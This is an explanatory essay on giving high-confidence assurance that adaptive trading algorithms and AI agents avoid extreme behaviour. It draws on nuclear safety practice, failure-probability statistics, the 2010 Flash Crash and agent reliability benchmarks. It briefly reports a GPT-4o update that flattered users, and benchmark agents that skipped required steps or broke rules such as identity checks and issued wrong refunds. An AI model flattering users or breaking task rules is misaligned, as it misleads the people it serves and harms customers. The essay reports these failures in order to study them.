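# High-confidence assurance that adaptive algorithms avoid extreme behaviour

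## Background: assuring algorithms that change quickly

An adaptive algorithm is one whose behaviour changes often, because its developers revise it or retrain it on new data, or because it learns while in use. Assurance is justified confidence that a system has a stated property, together with the evidence and argument behind that confidence. The most demanding assurance methods take years and rely on the system staying the same during that time, so they suit adaptive algorithms poorly. One response is to seek high confidence only that the algorithm does nothing extreme, and to accept weaker evidence about how well it does its job.

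In *Computer trading and systemic risk* (2012), Bloomfield and Wetherilt raised this possibility for the algorithms that trade on financial markets. Robin Bloomfield worked on software reliability at City University London and Anne Wetherilt worked at the Bank of England, though she gave her own views. The UK government had commissioned their review for a Foresight project on computer trading. The project's summary report, *The Future of Computer Trading in Financial Markets* (Government Office for Science, 2012), estimated that high-frequency trading alone made up about 30% of equity trading in the UK and possibly over 60% in the United States. Bloomfield and Wetherilt asked what markets might learn from the nuclear industry, where a failure can also do damage far beyond the firm that causes it.

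### Reactor protection and trading

A reactor protection system measures quantities such as pressure and coolant flow and shuts the reactor down when one of them crosses a set limit. The function is simple, but a modern system may run several hundred thousand lines of code on hundreds of processors. British nuclear regulators ask for two bodies of evidence about that code, an approach Bloomfield and Wetherilt summed up as "Do everything and do it at least twice". The developers must show that they specified, built and checked the system to a high standard, and a team independent of the suppliers must then examine the finished software again.

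The work includes mathematical proof, static analysis (examining the code without running it) and tests designed to abuse the system. Engineers also do statistical testing, running many thousands of simulated cases that resemble live operation and using the results to estimate reliability. For a new power station, Bloomfield and Wetherilt's "informed guess" was that the analysis would take tens if not hundreds of person-years, and the high-fidelity testing at least a year. They had no proper estimates to draw on, so these figures are reliable only to an order of magnitude.

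All this effort supports a modest-sounding claim. Britain's main reactor protection systems have had to fail no more than once in every 1,000 to 10,000 times they are needed. Designers of aircraft and defence systems often claim much higher reliability. The nuclear figure is enough because the systems are rarely needed and others, designed differently, back up the main ones. The method also suits the industry's slow pace of change. Operators revise their procedures over months, replace equipment over years and redesign plants over decades, so a year of testing is short compared with the life of what is tested.

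Trading firms work differently. In 2012, their developers built prototypes quickly, ran them on recorded market data to see what they would have done (known as backtesting), brought them into service gradually, and soon changed them again. The main elements of this practice are still in use. The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) by the Financial Conduct Authority, the British markets regulator, examined ten firms and found that they tested algorithms in simulated markets, in some cases on historical periods of stress, and then deployed them slowly and in phases. Some began with small pilot trades, which staff scrutinised closely. But at some firms the simulations lacked sophistication or covered too few market conditions, and firms that bought algorithms from outside relied on the vendor's own simulation tests.

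The nuclear industry's approach may not suit trading firms. If a firm updates an algorithm every week and tests each update for a year, it will have written about fifty later updates by the time the results arrive. The firm could update less often, but an algorithm that lags a year behind its market may be of little use.

Bloomfield and Wetherilt briefly suggested another approach. They noted that the properties of a trading algorithm that must be dependable may be very different from its overall function, and gave the example of "high confidence in lack of extreme behavior". A firm can tolerate mediocre trading on many days but may not survive a ruinous series of orders on a single afternoon. If only the absence of such extreme behaviour must be assured to the standard used for nuclear systems, a firm might be able to do the work within a week. This is far from obvious, since firms have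 the least data about extreme events. Bloomfield and Wetherilt did not try to settle the matter, and they listed the choice of suitable software engineering techniques among their open questions.

### A weekly-updated execution algorithm

Suppose that a broker runs an order-execution algorithm. *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, published by the Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, distinguishes execution algorithms, which carry out investment decisions made elsewhere, from trading algorithms, which make the decisions themselves. In this example, a pension fund has decided to buy 400,000 shares in a company. Placing the whole order at once would push the price up, so the algorithm splits this "parent order" into many small "child orders" and chooses the time, size and price of each. It handles 2,000 parent orders a week, and the broker's developers release a new version every Monday.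 A version is the algorithm as it stands between two changes.

The algorithm's overall performance is how well it does its job on average over the cases it handles, for instance how close the prices it pays are to the day's average. An example of extreme behaviour is buying ten times as many shares as the client ordered.

A demand is one occasion on which the system must act. For the reactor, it is an event that requires a shutdown, and for the broker's algorithm, it is one parent order. The probability of failure on demand, or pfd, is the chance that a randomly chosen demand in real use leads to a particular type of failure. The same algorithm therefore has one pfd for paying a somewhat poor price and another, ideally far smaller, for buying ten times too much.

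The same pfd can be excellent or useless, depending on how often demands occur. If a reactor needs its protection system once a year, a system with a pfd of 1 in 10,000 would fail about once in 10,000 years. The broker's algorithm receives roughly 104,000 demands a year, so with the same pfd it would fail about ten times a year.

Frequent demands do have the advantage of providing experience quickly. Bloomfield and Wetherilt estimated that, after many years of computer-based protection across France, the systems had probably responded to only about 500 real trips. The broker collects that many demands in a day and a half, but they all concern the current version, and a new one arrives on Monday.

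### Why a deterministic program has a failure probability

A program does not wear out as a valve does. It is deterministic in the sense that if it fails in certain circumstances, it fails every time those circumstances recur. Some engineers have therefore argued that software has no failure probability and is simply either correct or faulty.

Bloomfield and Wetherilt gave the usual reply that nobody knows which inputs will make the program fail or when those inputs will arrive. The failures therefore occur irregularly, and people can describe them only with probabilities, even though each one follows strictly from the code.

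Suppose that whenever the exchange takes more than thirty seconds to confirm a purchase, the broker's algorithm wrongly treats the child order as unfilled and sends it again. Replaying the same order with the same delay will always produce the same duplicate purchase. In quiet markets, only one parent order in 100,000 meets such a delay, so the pfd for this failure is 1 in 100,000 and the broker can expect one duplicate about every fifty weeks. When the exchange is overloaded, one parent order in 500 meets the delay, so the pfd rises to 1 in 500 and the broker can expect four duplicates a week, even though the code has not changed.

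What has changed is the operational profile, the probability distribution of the demands that a system meets in use. If Q(x) is the probability that the next demand is x, and F is the set of demands on which the program fails, then

pfd = the sum of Q(x) over all x in F.

F depends on the code and can change with a new version, while Q depends on the conditions in which the code runs and can change with a new client or market. A pfd is therefore a property of a program in a particular use, and a figure for quiet markets is weak evidence about the pfd in busy ones.

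A second kind of uncertainty concerns the assessor's own reasoning. Bloomfield and Wetherilt called the first kind aleatory, or "uncertainty in the world", and the second epistemic. In their two examples of epistemic uncertainty, an assessor may doubt whether the test cases represent real operation, or may doubt the test oracle, the means by which testers decide whether the program passed. Both doubts apply to the broker. If its simulator confirms every purchase instantly, testing will not reveal the duplicate-order fault, however many tests are run. If the simulator does produce delays but the oracle checks only the average price, testers may record a pass even when the fault occurs. Better evidence, such as a comparison of the simulator's delays with the exchange's real ones, can reduce this uncertainty.

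Bloomfield and Wetherilt described the first kind of uncertainty as irreducible, which is slightly oversimplified. An engineer who finds a fault by reading the code learns something about which inputs cause failure, so part of this uncertainty is reducible, but reading the code cannot show which afternoon the exchange will be slow.

A claim such as "the pfd is below 1 in 10,000" describes uncertainty in the world, but not how confident we should be in the claim itself. That confidence depends on the tests, the simulator and the assumptions behind them. A useful claim therefore includes both a bound on the pfd and a degree of confidence in that bound.

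### Three ways to change, and what happens to the evidence

When an algorithm changes, evidence about the old version does not automatically apply to the new one. How much of it still applies depends on the kind of change.

An algorithm can change because its developers revise it. If the broker's programmers rewrite the rule that sets the size of each child order, all the earlier evidence strictly concerns a different program. But the programmers know which lines they changed, and they can try to show that the rest of the code behaves as before. If it does, some of the old evidence still counts, though this is a judgement and can be wrong. Most of the ten firms that the FCA reviewed had a written definition of a "material change", and some also looked for material changes that staff had failed to class as material.

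Under the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, a material change is any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance, and firms must retest after each one. The briefing is guidance, not binding law. One of ESMA's examples is using an existing algorithm in a new market. The code stays the same, but the operational profile changes, which is enough to invalidate an earlier pfd estimate.

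Periodic retraining changes the numerical weights in a statistical model without changing the code. Suppose the broker's algorithm times its child orders with a model that predicts the price one second ahead, and the broker refits this model every weekend on the latest data. The old and new versions may have identical code and still act differently, and nobody can review a change in a thousand weights the way a programmer reviews a change in ten lines of code. Such retraining is ordinary practice. When the AFM surveyed a sample of Dutch high-frequency trading firms in 2022, 80% to 100% of their algorithms for shares and futures had a machine-learning component, and the firms updated the weights regularly.

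In those algorithms, the models only predicted prices, and hand-written rules turned each prediction into one of a few permitted actions, such as sending or cancelling an order. Retraining could change when an algorithm acted but could not add new actions. This helps with assurance because evidence about the rules remains valid after retraining, provided that it holds for every prediction the model might make.

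ESMA says firms should consider retesting an algorithm after certain changes, including retraining. It also warns that a series of small recalibrations, each too minor to trigger a test, can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. A broker that compares each version only with the previous one could miss this drift. Comparing each version with the last fully tested one would be safer.

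Algorithms that learn during use are the hardest to assure, because each order they handle changes how they handle the next, so there is no fixed version to examine. The AFM found no firm in its 2022 sample that used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. By 2026 the regulator was treating self-learning execution as a present concern. Its *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) describes models that adjust the pace and aggressiveness of their trading as conditions change. It warns that their behaviour may drift while the code stays the same, because the data change, the market enters a new phase, or the market reacts to the algorithm's own trades. Further training can also weaken safeguards that developers built in earlier, so the AFM wants firms to be able to show that these safeguards still work after deployment and after retraining.

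The algorithm the broker tests on Monday may therefore have changed by Tuesday. The broker could switch off learning between releases and test each frozen state, which turns the problem back into periodic retraining. Or it could seek assurance about something that learning cannot change, such as a fixed cap on the number of shares the algorithm may buy for one client. Evidence about the cap remains valid for as long as the cap stays in place, however much the algorithm learns.

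## Extreme behaviour and overall performance

Extreme behaviour is an action, or the effect of an action, that crosses a stated limit of tolerable harm. For the broker's algorithm, a limit on actions might be never to buy more shares than the client ordered. A limit on effects might be that no parent order costs the client 50,000 more than a simple buying method would have. The broker can check an action before the order leaves its computers. Effects depend partly on how other traders respond, so the broker learns of them only afterwards, but they are closer to what the client cares about.

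If h(x) is the harm that results from demand x, and L is the limit, then

probability of extreme behaviour = P(h(X) > L),

where X is a random demand from the operational profile. This is the pfd for one particular type of failure. Somebody has to choose L before seeing the results, because a firm that chooses it afterwards can always pick a limit that its worst day respected. Bloomfield and Wetherilt observed that the nuclear industry had numerical targets for tolerable risk and that financial markets had none, so a trading firm has no agreed value of L to adopt.

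An algorithm can be bad without being extreme. One that pays a cent too much on every order has low average quality but may never cross a limit. A bug that misprints the date on a report may harm nobody, and code without bugs can still cause a disaster by doing exactly what its designers specified. An algorithm that gives small clients slightly worse prices than large ones is unfair, but only a comparison between the two groups will reveal it. These faults may matter a great deal, and they need separate tests.

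### Two versions of the broker's algorithm

Suppose the broker must choose between two versions. Compared with the simple buying method, Version A saves the client 1.00 on almost every order but loses 100,000 once per million orders. Version B saves 1.20 but loses 100,000 twice per million orders. The extreme losses reduce the average saving by 0.10 for A and 0.20 for B, leaving 0.90 for A and 1.00 for B. B is better on average but has twice as many extreme losses. At 104,000 orders a year, the broker can expect an extreme loss about every five years with B and about every ten with A.

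Value at risk and expected shortfall are two standard measures of bad outcomes in finance. *Systemic risk arising from computer based trading* (Danielsson and Zer, 2012, Government Office for Science) discusses both as possible measures of danger to whole markets. If R is the result of an order and p is a small probability such as 1%, value at risk is the result Q for which P(R ≤ Q) = p, so only a share p of orders have results that bad or worse. Expected shortfall is the average result over that worst share p, which equals E[R | R ≤ Q] when results vary continuously.

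| Measure | Version A | Version B | Better version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean result per order | saves 0.90 | saves 1.00 | B |
| Probability of losing over 50,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 in 1,000,000 | A |
| Value at risk, worst 1% | saves 1.00 | saves 1.20 | B |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% | loses 9.00 | loses 18.80 | A |

Value at risk favours B because the extreme losses are too rare to reach the cut-off. Even with p at 1 in 100,000, it would show a saving of 1.20 for B. Expected shortfall includes the extreme losses but averages them with thousands of ordinary orders, and the resulting loss of 18.80 does not look alarming. The probability of crossing a limit isolates the extreme events but does not measure how far past the limit they go, so a loss of 100,000 counts the same as a loss of 100 million. A firm that relies on this measure also needs some idea of the largest possible loss.

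Variance is a poor substitute for any of these. Suppose Version C either saves 200 or loses 198 on each order, with equal odds. Its standard deviation is 199, compared with about 100 for A and 141 for B, yet it never loses more than 198. Danielsson and Zer similarly noted that volatility is a good measure of risk for share prices only if returns follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, and real returns have fatter tails, meaning more very large gains and losses. They also noted that most measures of systemic risk dealt with daily events of 1% probability, which happen two or three times a year, and advised against extrapolating from these to much rarer ones. They were writing about crises, but the same caution applies to the broker, who could know the worst 1% of orders very well and still know little about the worst one in a million.

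It isn't obvious that the broker should prefer A. The mean already includes the extreme losses, so a broker that can easily absorb 100,000 and cares only about money should choose B. The case for A depends on costs that the 100,000 leaves out, such as a lost client, a fine or damage to other traders. If each extreme event really costs K, the two versions are equally good when

1.00 − K/1,000,000 = 1.20 − 2K/1,000,000,

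which gives K = 200,000. Above that figure A is better. If one such loss would bankrupt the broker, the average over a million orders is misleading anyway, because the broker would not be around to handle the rest of them.

In practice the broker doesn't know the loss rates and has to estimate them by testing. A test of 100,000 orders, nearly a year's trading, will contain no extreme loss about 90% of the time for A and 82% of the time for B. If the broker tests both versions independently, there is a 74% chance that neither test will contain an extreme loss. B will then appear to save 0.20 more per order, double its true advantage, and will match or beat A on every measure in the table. Expected shortfall doesn't help, because it averages only losses that are in the data. The broker would need far larger samples to tell the two loss rates apart.

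### Safety and liveness properties

In the 1970s, Leslie Lamport introduced a related distinction in computer science between safety and liveness properties. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, for example that the algorithm never buys more than 400,000 shares for this client. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as the algorithm completing the order.

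If a program violates a safety property, it does so at a definite moment and nothing it does later can undo the violation, so a monitor can detect it. A liveness property requires only that something eventually happen, so no finite observation can show that a program has violated it. Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. For example, "the algorithm completes the order by the close of trading" is a safety property because a monitor can tell at the close whether the algorithm has failed.

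The absence of extreme behaviour is a safety property if the limit applies to something observable in a single run. Average performance is neither a safety nor a liveness property, because it is defined over a set of runs, not a single run. The absence of extreme behaviour is easier to assure in this respect, because a separate mechanism may be able to block a forbidden action but cannot block a poor average. However, a program that does nothing satisfies every safety property about its own actions, so satisfying these properties does not show that a program performs well.

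### Harmful inaction, drastic actions and small errors

Doing nothing can be extreme. The worst thing a reactor protection system can do is fail to shut the reactor down. AI agents, language models that use software tools to carry out tasks, often fail by omission too. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a set of tests for such agents, more than half of the failures of GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini-3-Pro came from skipping required steps. A limit on actions alone would miss these failures, so the limit has to cover effects or come with a deadline for actions that the system must take.

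A drastic action, however, may be the right one. Shutting down a reactor is about the most drastic thing a protection system can do, and it is also the system's purpose. A needless shutdown is usually tolerable, but it costs money and disturbs the plant, which carries its own risks. Bloomfield and Wetherilt therefore wanted designers to set separate targets for failures to act and for false alarms, for example one false alarm every ten years. The broker could do the same for a rule that cancels all open orders when the price feed fails.

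Small errors can also add up. If a fault costs clients an extra 5 per order, no single order comes near the limit, but at 2,000 orders a week the total reaches 100,000 in ten weeks. The broker can set a second limit on the total loss in a week, but there will be less evidence that the algorithm stays within it, because each demand is now a week of trading and there are only 52 in a year.

### Failures of algorithms, venues and whole markets

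Each of these cases involves a single algorithm. Bloomfield and Wetherilt sorted trading failures into problems with individual algorithms, problems at trading venues, and problems that arise when algorithms interact.

An individual algorithm may send mistaken sell orders across many shares, or so many messages that it overwhelms the exchange. "Fat finger" trades, in which a person presses the wrong key, belong to the same class. Haldane (2011), then an executive director of the Bank of England, said in his speech *The race to zero* that an American firm became insolvent in 16 seconds in 2003 after an employee accidentally switched on an algorithm, and that the firm took 47 minutes to notice.

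The system that matches a venue's buyers with sellers may stop, the data feed may fail, or the venue may wrongly cancel orders. The broker cannot prevent these failures, but it can test how its algorithm responds to them. Failures of interaction are the hardest to understand. Bloomfield and Wetherilt mentioned prices that plunge and recover within moments, possibly because somebody is trying out a new algorithm in the live market.

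The best-known interaction failure is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. Investors were already nervous about European debt when one institution started an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth over $4 billion. The algorithm set its selling pace by the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. According to Haldane, 27,000 contracts changed hands in one 14-second period, but net purchases were only 200. This reselling raised the trading volume, and CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) explained, from the regulators' official report, that the algorithm responded to higher volume by selling faster.

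FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reported that the seller sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. At 2:45 p.m. an automatic control at the exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds, after which prices steadied and began to recover. The algorithm kept selling into the rising market for several more minutes.

By then the trouble had spread to individual shares. So many buyers and sellers had withdrawn that some trades went through at placeholder prices, which dealers post only to meet their formal obligations. Accenture's shares fell from $40 to one cent, while Sotheby's rose from $34 to $99,999.99. The Dow Jones index lost nearly 1,000 points, and about $1 trillion of market value briefly disappeared.

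The selling algorithm was arguably not within reasonable limits. The institution using it had made a sale of similar size within the previous year, through a mixture of manual trading and algorithms that, unlike this one, considered price and time. Selling the first 75,000 contracts then took more than five hours. A simple price limit might have stopped the 2010 sale early.

The high-frequency traders are a clearer example of harmless parts adding up to a harmful whole. *The Flash Crash* used the exchange's audit records to show that these firms traded in the same way on 6 May as on the three days before it, and concluded that they did not cause the crash. Haldane, drawing on the official report, thought that they had helped to spread it. Both can be true, since conduct that is harmless in a calm market may be destructive in a falling one. Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*, a statement he made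 as a commissioner of one of the two regulators, likewise found "no one culprit". Haldane also pointed out that some participants had stopped trading because they could no longer trust the prices, which was prudent for each firm but left the market with fewer buyers.

A firm that examines only its own algorithm cannot rule out this kind of failure. It can show at most that the algorithm keeps to stated limits on its own actions, including in simulated markets where other participants behave badly. Exchanges and regulators have to assess whether the market as a whole stays within tolerable limits.

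### Does a better average mean fewer extremes?

It would save a lot of work if better algorithms were automatically safer. The argument is that extreme failures are a subset of failures, so an algorithm that makes fewer mistakes should make fewer catastrophic ones. To see what it assumes, write

expected extreme events = N × P(failure) × P(extreme | failure),

where N is the number of demands. The argument works if a better average reflects a lower P(failure), and if neither of the other two terms rises enough to cancel the gain.

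Each of these assumptions can fail. Version B has a better average than A because it saves more on ordinary orders, even though it fails more often. Average scores can also omit the relevant harm, as they did in April 2025, when OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users and withdrew it within days. Success can also increase N. If a new version halves the failure rate but the broker then wins three times as many orders, the number of failures rises by half. P(extreme | failure) may rise if people trust a better system more and so give it larger orders or check it less.

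Financial markets may have followed this pattern. Haldane reported that the gap between buying and selling prices for British shares, adjusted for volatility, fell roughly tenfold after 2004. This made trading cheaper on ordinary days, but many of the fast traders who had helped to lower the cost pulled back during the Flash Crash of 2010. The Government Office for Science agreed that it had become easier overall to trade without moving the price, but thought this ease had also become more likely to vanish at times. Danielsson and Zer were less sure that markets had become more dangerous. Prices recovered on the same day as the Flash Crash, so they suspected that fast trading might make some crashes less severe even while it created new feedback loops.

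*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence on AI agents. The researchers tested 15 language models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released over 24 months, up to mid-2026. They used 165 general assistance tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks, such as refunds and changes to flight bookings, from the τ-bench benchmark. Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers defined consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate. An agent that succeeds all five times or fails all five times scores 1, and one that succeeds four times scores 0.36.

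Accuracy rose much faster than reliability, a score combining the agents' consistency, their robustness to faults and rewording, and how well their stated confidence matched their results. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The team reported on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

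But consistency is a weak guide to extreme behaviour, since an agent that issues the same ruinous refund five times out of five is perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues measured harmful conduct separately, using a language model to judge whether the agents had broken rules such as the requirement to check a customer's identity. They kept this measure out of the reliability score because an average could hide rare catastrophes. Newer models broke far fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation and a few serious violations remained.

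The tracker's scores also allow a rough check on P(extreme | failure). The least accurate agent, which completed 16.7% of its tasks, broke a rule in about a third of cases, whereas the most accurate, at 80.0%, did so in about 1%. This supports the argument that better agents are safer. But the severity of violations was only loosely related to accuracy. On a scale where higher scores mean milder harm, an agent with 27.9% accuracy scored 0.73 and one with 79.0% scored 0.47. The accurate agents had few violations, so their severity scores are uncertain, but these scores give little reason to assume that a better agent's remaining failures are milder.

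The strongest models do better on other tests. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) has 467 tasks made up of long chains of software requests. The leading models' average success rates were only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points higher than the share of tasks they completed five times out of five. For the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, the gap was 26.3 points. In *GuardianAgentBench*, more capable models were also generally safer. Inconsistency may therefore be declining among the leading models on some kinds of work, even if GAIA does not show it.

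Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, examined worst cases directly by having eight models collect records from a deliberately faulty data service and scoring 50 runs per model from 0 to 1. GPT-5 and the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had nearly equal averages, 0.930 and 0.924, but GPT-5's worst run scored 0 and Haiku's scored 0.787. Expected shortfall, the average over the worst fifth of runs, was 0.720 for GPT-5 and 0.799 for Haiku. Yet GPT-5 reached 0.9 in 72% of its runs and Haiku in 60%, so GPT-5 is the better choice for a user who needs 0.9. Claude Fable 5 had both the best average and the best worst run. A low score meant that the set of records was incomplete or wrong, which is a failure to do the job but may harm nobody.

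Taken together, the studies suggest that algorithms with better average performance usually have fewer harmful failures, but there are enough exceptions that a firm cannot infer one from the other. In *New Paper*, a blog post about their study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that reliability might stop being a separate concern if accuracy became high enough. For autonomous work with high stakes, they put the threshold at 99.9% to 99.999%. At 99.999%, the broker's algorithm would still fail on about one order a year, and the average does not show whether that failure would cost 5 or 5 million. Benchmarks of this size cannot show it either, because five runs of 26 tasks give only 130 results per model. If one run in 10,000 ended in disaster, about 99% of such tests would contain no disasters.

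## What testing can show about rare events

A test in which nothing extreme happens is still evidence, and a short calculation shows how much. Suppose the broker tests a version on n parent orders, picked at random from the operational profile, and none leads to extreme behaviour. If the pfd for extreme behaviour is p, each order passes with probability 1 − p, and all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The broker wants n to be large enough that a version with an unacceptable p would pass only 5% of the time:

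(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Since ln 0.05 is close to −3, the broker needs about 3/p failure-free tests for 95% confidence that the pfd is below p. For 99% confidence, ln 0.01 replaces ln 0.05 and the number rises to about 4.6/p.

| Claimed pfd below | Tests for 95% confidence | Tests for 99% confidence | Weeks or years of the broker's orders (95%) |
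|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 1.5 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 15 weeks |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 29 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 29,000 years |

The same multiples appear in a table in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the table.

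One failure-free week of live trading, or 2,000 orders, supports only a claim that the pfd is below about 1 in 670. If the broker can tolerate one extreme event in ten years, it needs a pfd of about 1 in a million. Showing that would take 29 years of failure-free live trading, or about 3 million orders. Five computers, each simulating one parent order per second, could run that many in a week, so computing power may not be the obstacle. But the tests count only if the simulator reproduces rare conditions such as long exchange delays.

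Good versions can also fail to meet this rule. A version with a pfd of 1 in 100,000 fails a tenth as often as a limit of 1 in 10,000 allows, yet it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 tests. If it fails once and the broker leaves it unchanged, the broker needs about 47,000 tests in total, with no further failure, to make the same claim. If the broker fixes the fault, the result is a new version, and strictly the count starts again.

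### What 95% confidence means

The 5% is the chance that a bad version passes the test, not the chance that a version that has passed is bad. That also depends on how many bad versions the developers produce.

Suppose that 10 of every 100 versions are almost perfect and the other 90 have a probability of failure on demand just above 1 in 10,000. After 30,000 tests each, all 10 good versions will probably have passed, along with 4 or 5 of the bad ones. A version that passes therefore has only about a 69% chance of being good. If 90 of the 100 had been good, the chance would be over 99%. The same test gives "95% confidence" in both cases.

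Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, distinguish this classical kind of confidence from the Bayesian kind, which is the probability, given all the evidence, that the failure rate is below the bound. They note that people commonly base decisions on either. The Bayesian kind is closer to what the broker wants to know, but it requires the broker to state a belief about the version before the test starts.

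### Why testing alone cannot establish extremely low failure rates

Two papers published in 1993 argued that some of the failure rates engineers ask of software are too low for anyone to verify. They were *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, by Littlewood and Strigini, and *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli.

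Some systems need very low failure rates. The best-known requirement is that civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. The aviation rule exempted software faults from the requirement, which Littlewood and Strigini thought unreasonable because passengers are at risk whatever the cause.

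Nobody can assume that complex software is free of design faults, and the search for them is hard to speed up. An engineer can test a beam with far more than its normal load and infer that it will be safe under the normal load. But software fails on particular combinations of events, so surviving a heavy load is weak evidence that it will handle a combination nobody has tried.

That leaves long periods of operation, where the best possible news is that nothing fails. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, Littlewood and Strigini derived the probability that a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure will survive another t hours:

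t₀ / (t₀ + t).

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so however long the system has run, there is an even chance that it will fail before it has run that long again. An even chance of surviving another billion hours therefore requires a billion hours of testing, or about 114,000 years on one machine. An observer who already has a favourable opinion of the system needs less testing, but the conclusion then rests mostly on that opinion. Someone who concludes from only a thousand hours of testing that the median time to failure is a million hours must essentially have believed it beforehand.

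Finding and fixing faults during the test does not justify the claim, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first and the rest take longer and longer to find. In one command-and-control system, the first 40 failures took 6,380 units of running time, after which the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units, or 1/22 of the time spent. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, the estimate had risen to 1,054 units, or 1/70 of the time spent. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. A fix can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one.

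Other kinds of evidence don't make up for the limits of testing. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, this is about 92%, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance that the new product misses its target. A mathematical proof can contain mistakes, and it applies to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones.

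Engineers can also run several separately written programs and have them vote on the output. If the programs failed independently, three mediocre ones could form a very reliable system. In experiments their failures were not independent, partly because some inputs are hard for every programmer. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that experiments cannot establish independence at very low failure rates, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it.

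Littlewood and Strigini accepted that such reliable software might exist, but thought that nobody would know until it had been in use for a very long time. They saw more promise in designing the surrounding system so that no single program has to be that reliable. British nuclear guidelines took this approach, and did not allow anyone to assume a probability of failure on demand below 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software.

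I think the argument is sound for a billion hours but weak against a claim of 1 in 1,000. The level at which it starts to apply depends on how much testing is possible before the answer is needed. That level is around 1 in 10,000 for a reactor with a year of tests, and around 1 in 670 for the broker if it relies only on a week of live orders.

American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. Zhao and colleagues report that the RAND Corporation applied the 3/p rule to that rate and calculated that a fleet of autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe as those drivers. Waymo had driven a little over 20 million miles on public roads by 2020. All 275 million miles would also have to test the same version of the vehicle, but developers update their vehicles as the miles accumulate.

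### Using evidence from before the test

An assessor usually knows something about a system before testing it. For instance, engineers may have verified its emergency braking separately or run the system in simulation. Bayesian inference lets the assessor use this knowledge. They express their initial beliefs about the failure rate as a probability distribution, called the prior, and update it with the test results.

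A full prior assigns a probability to every possible range of failure rates, and nobody has opinions that detailed. The prior's exact shape hardly matters when data are plentiful, but when the data consist of zero failures, a curve chosen for mathematical convenience can largely determine the conclusion without anyone noticing.

Conservative Bayesian inference, or CBI, asks for less. In the version that Zhao and colleagues applied to vehicles, the assessor makes two statements about the unknown fatality rate X:

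P(X ≤ ε) = θ and P(X ≥ p_l) = 1.

Here ε is the rate the engineers were aiming for, θ is the assessor's confidence that they achieved it, and p_l is a lower limit on the rate for any vehicle, because tyres burst and engines fail. Infinitely many priors fit these two statements. CBI finds the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test, so any other prior that fits them would give at least as much.

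With no fatalities in n miles, this worst prior has only two points. It puts all of the favourable probability θ exactly at ε, the worst rate that still meets the goal, since such a vehicle is the least likely of the good ones to have a clean record. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above p, the bound that the assessor wants to establish. A vehicle there is unacceptable, but only barely, so it has the best chance of any unacceptable vehicle of getting through the test. Bayes' theorem then gives

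confidence that X ≤ p = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

For small rates, the number of miles needed to reach confidence c is therefore approximately

n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε).

Zhao and colleagues set p at the human rate and the goal, ε, 100 times lower. With 90% prior confidence that the vehicle met this goal, they would need 69 million fatality-free miles, a quarter of RAND's figure, to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as a human driver. With only 10% prior confidence, they would need 476 million, considerably more than RAND's. The required mileage equals RAND's when prior confidence is about 50%.

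The broker could reason in the same way. If it is 90% confident before testing that a version's pfd is below 1 in a million, it needs about 7,500 failure-free tests to be 95% confident that the pfd is below 1 in 10,000. The 3/p rule requires 30,000 tests for the same confidence.

No number of tests can support a claim that the failure rate is below ε, because the assessor's prior does not rule out a rate of exactly ε. Failures also greatly increase the testing that CBI requires. A nearly perfect vehicle would almost never have a fatal accident, so the pessimistic interpretation of one is that the vehicle was never nearly perfect. In one example, showing a fatality rate 20% below the human rate after 43 deaths requires 79 billion miles with the same 90% prior, compared with 5 billion by the classical method.

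### Where the prior confidence comes from

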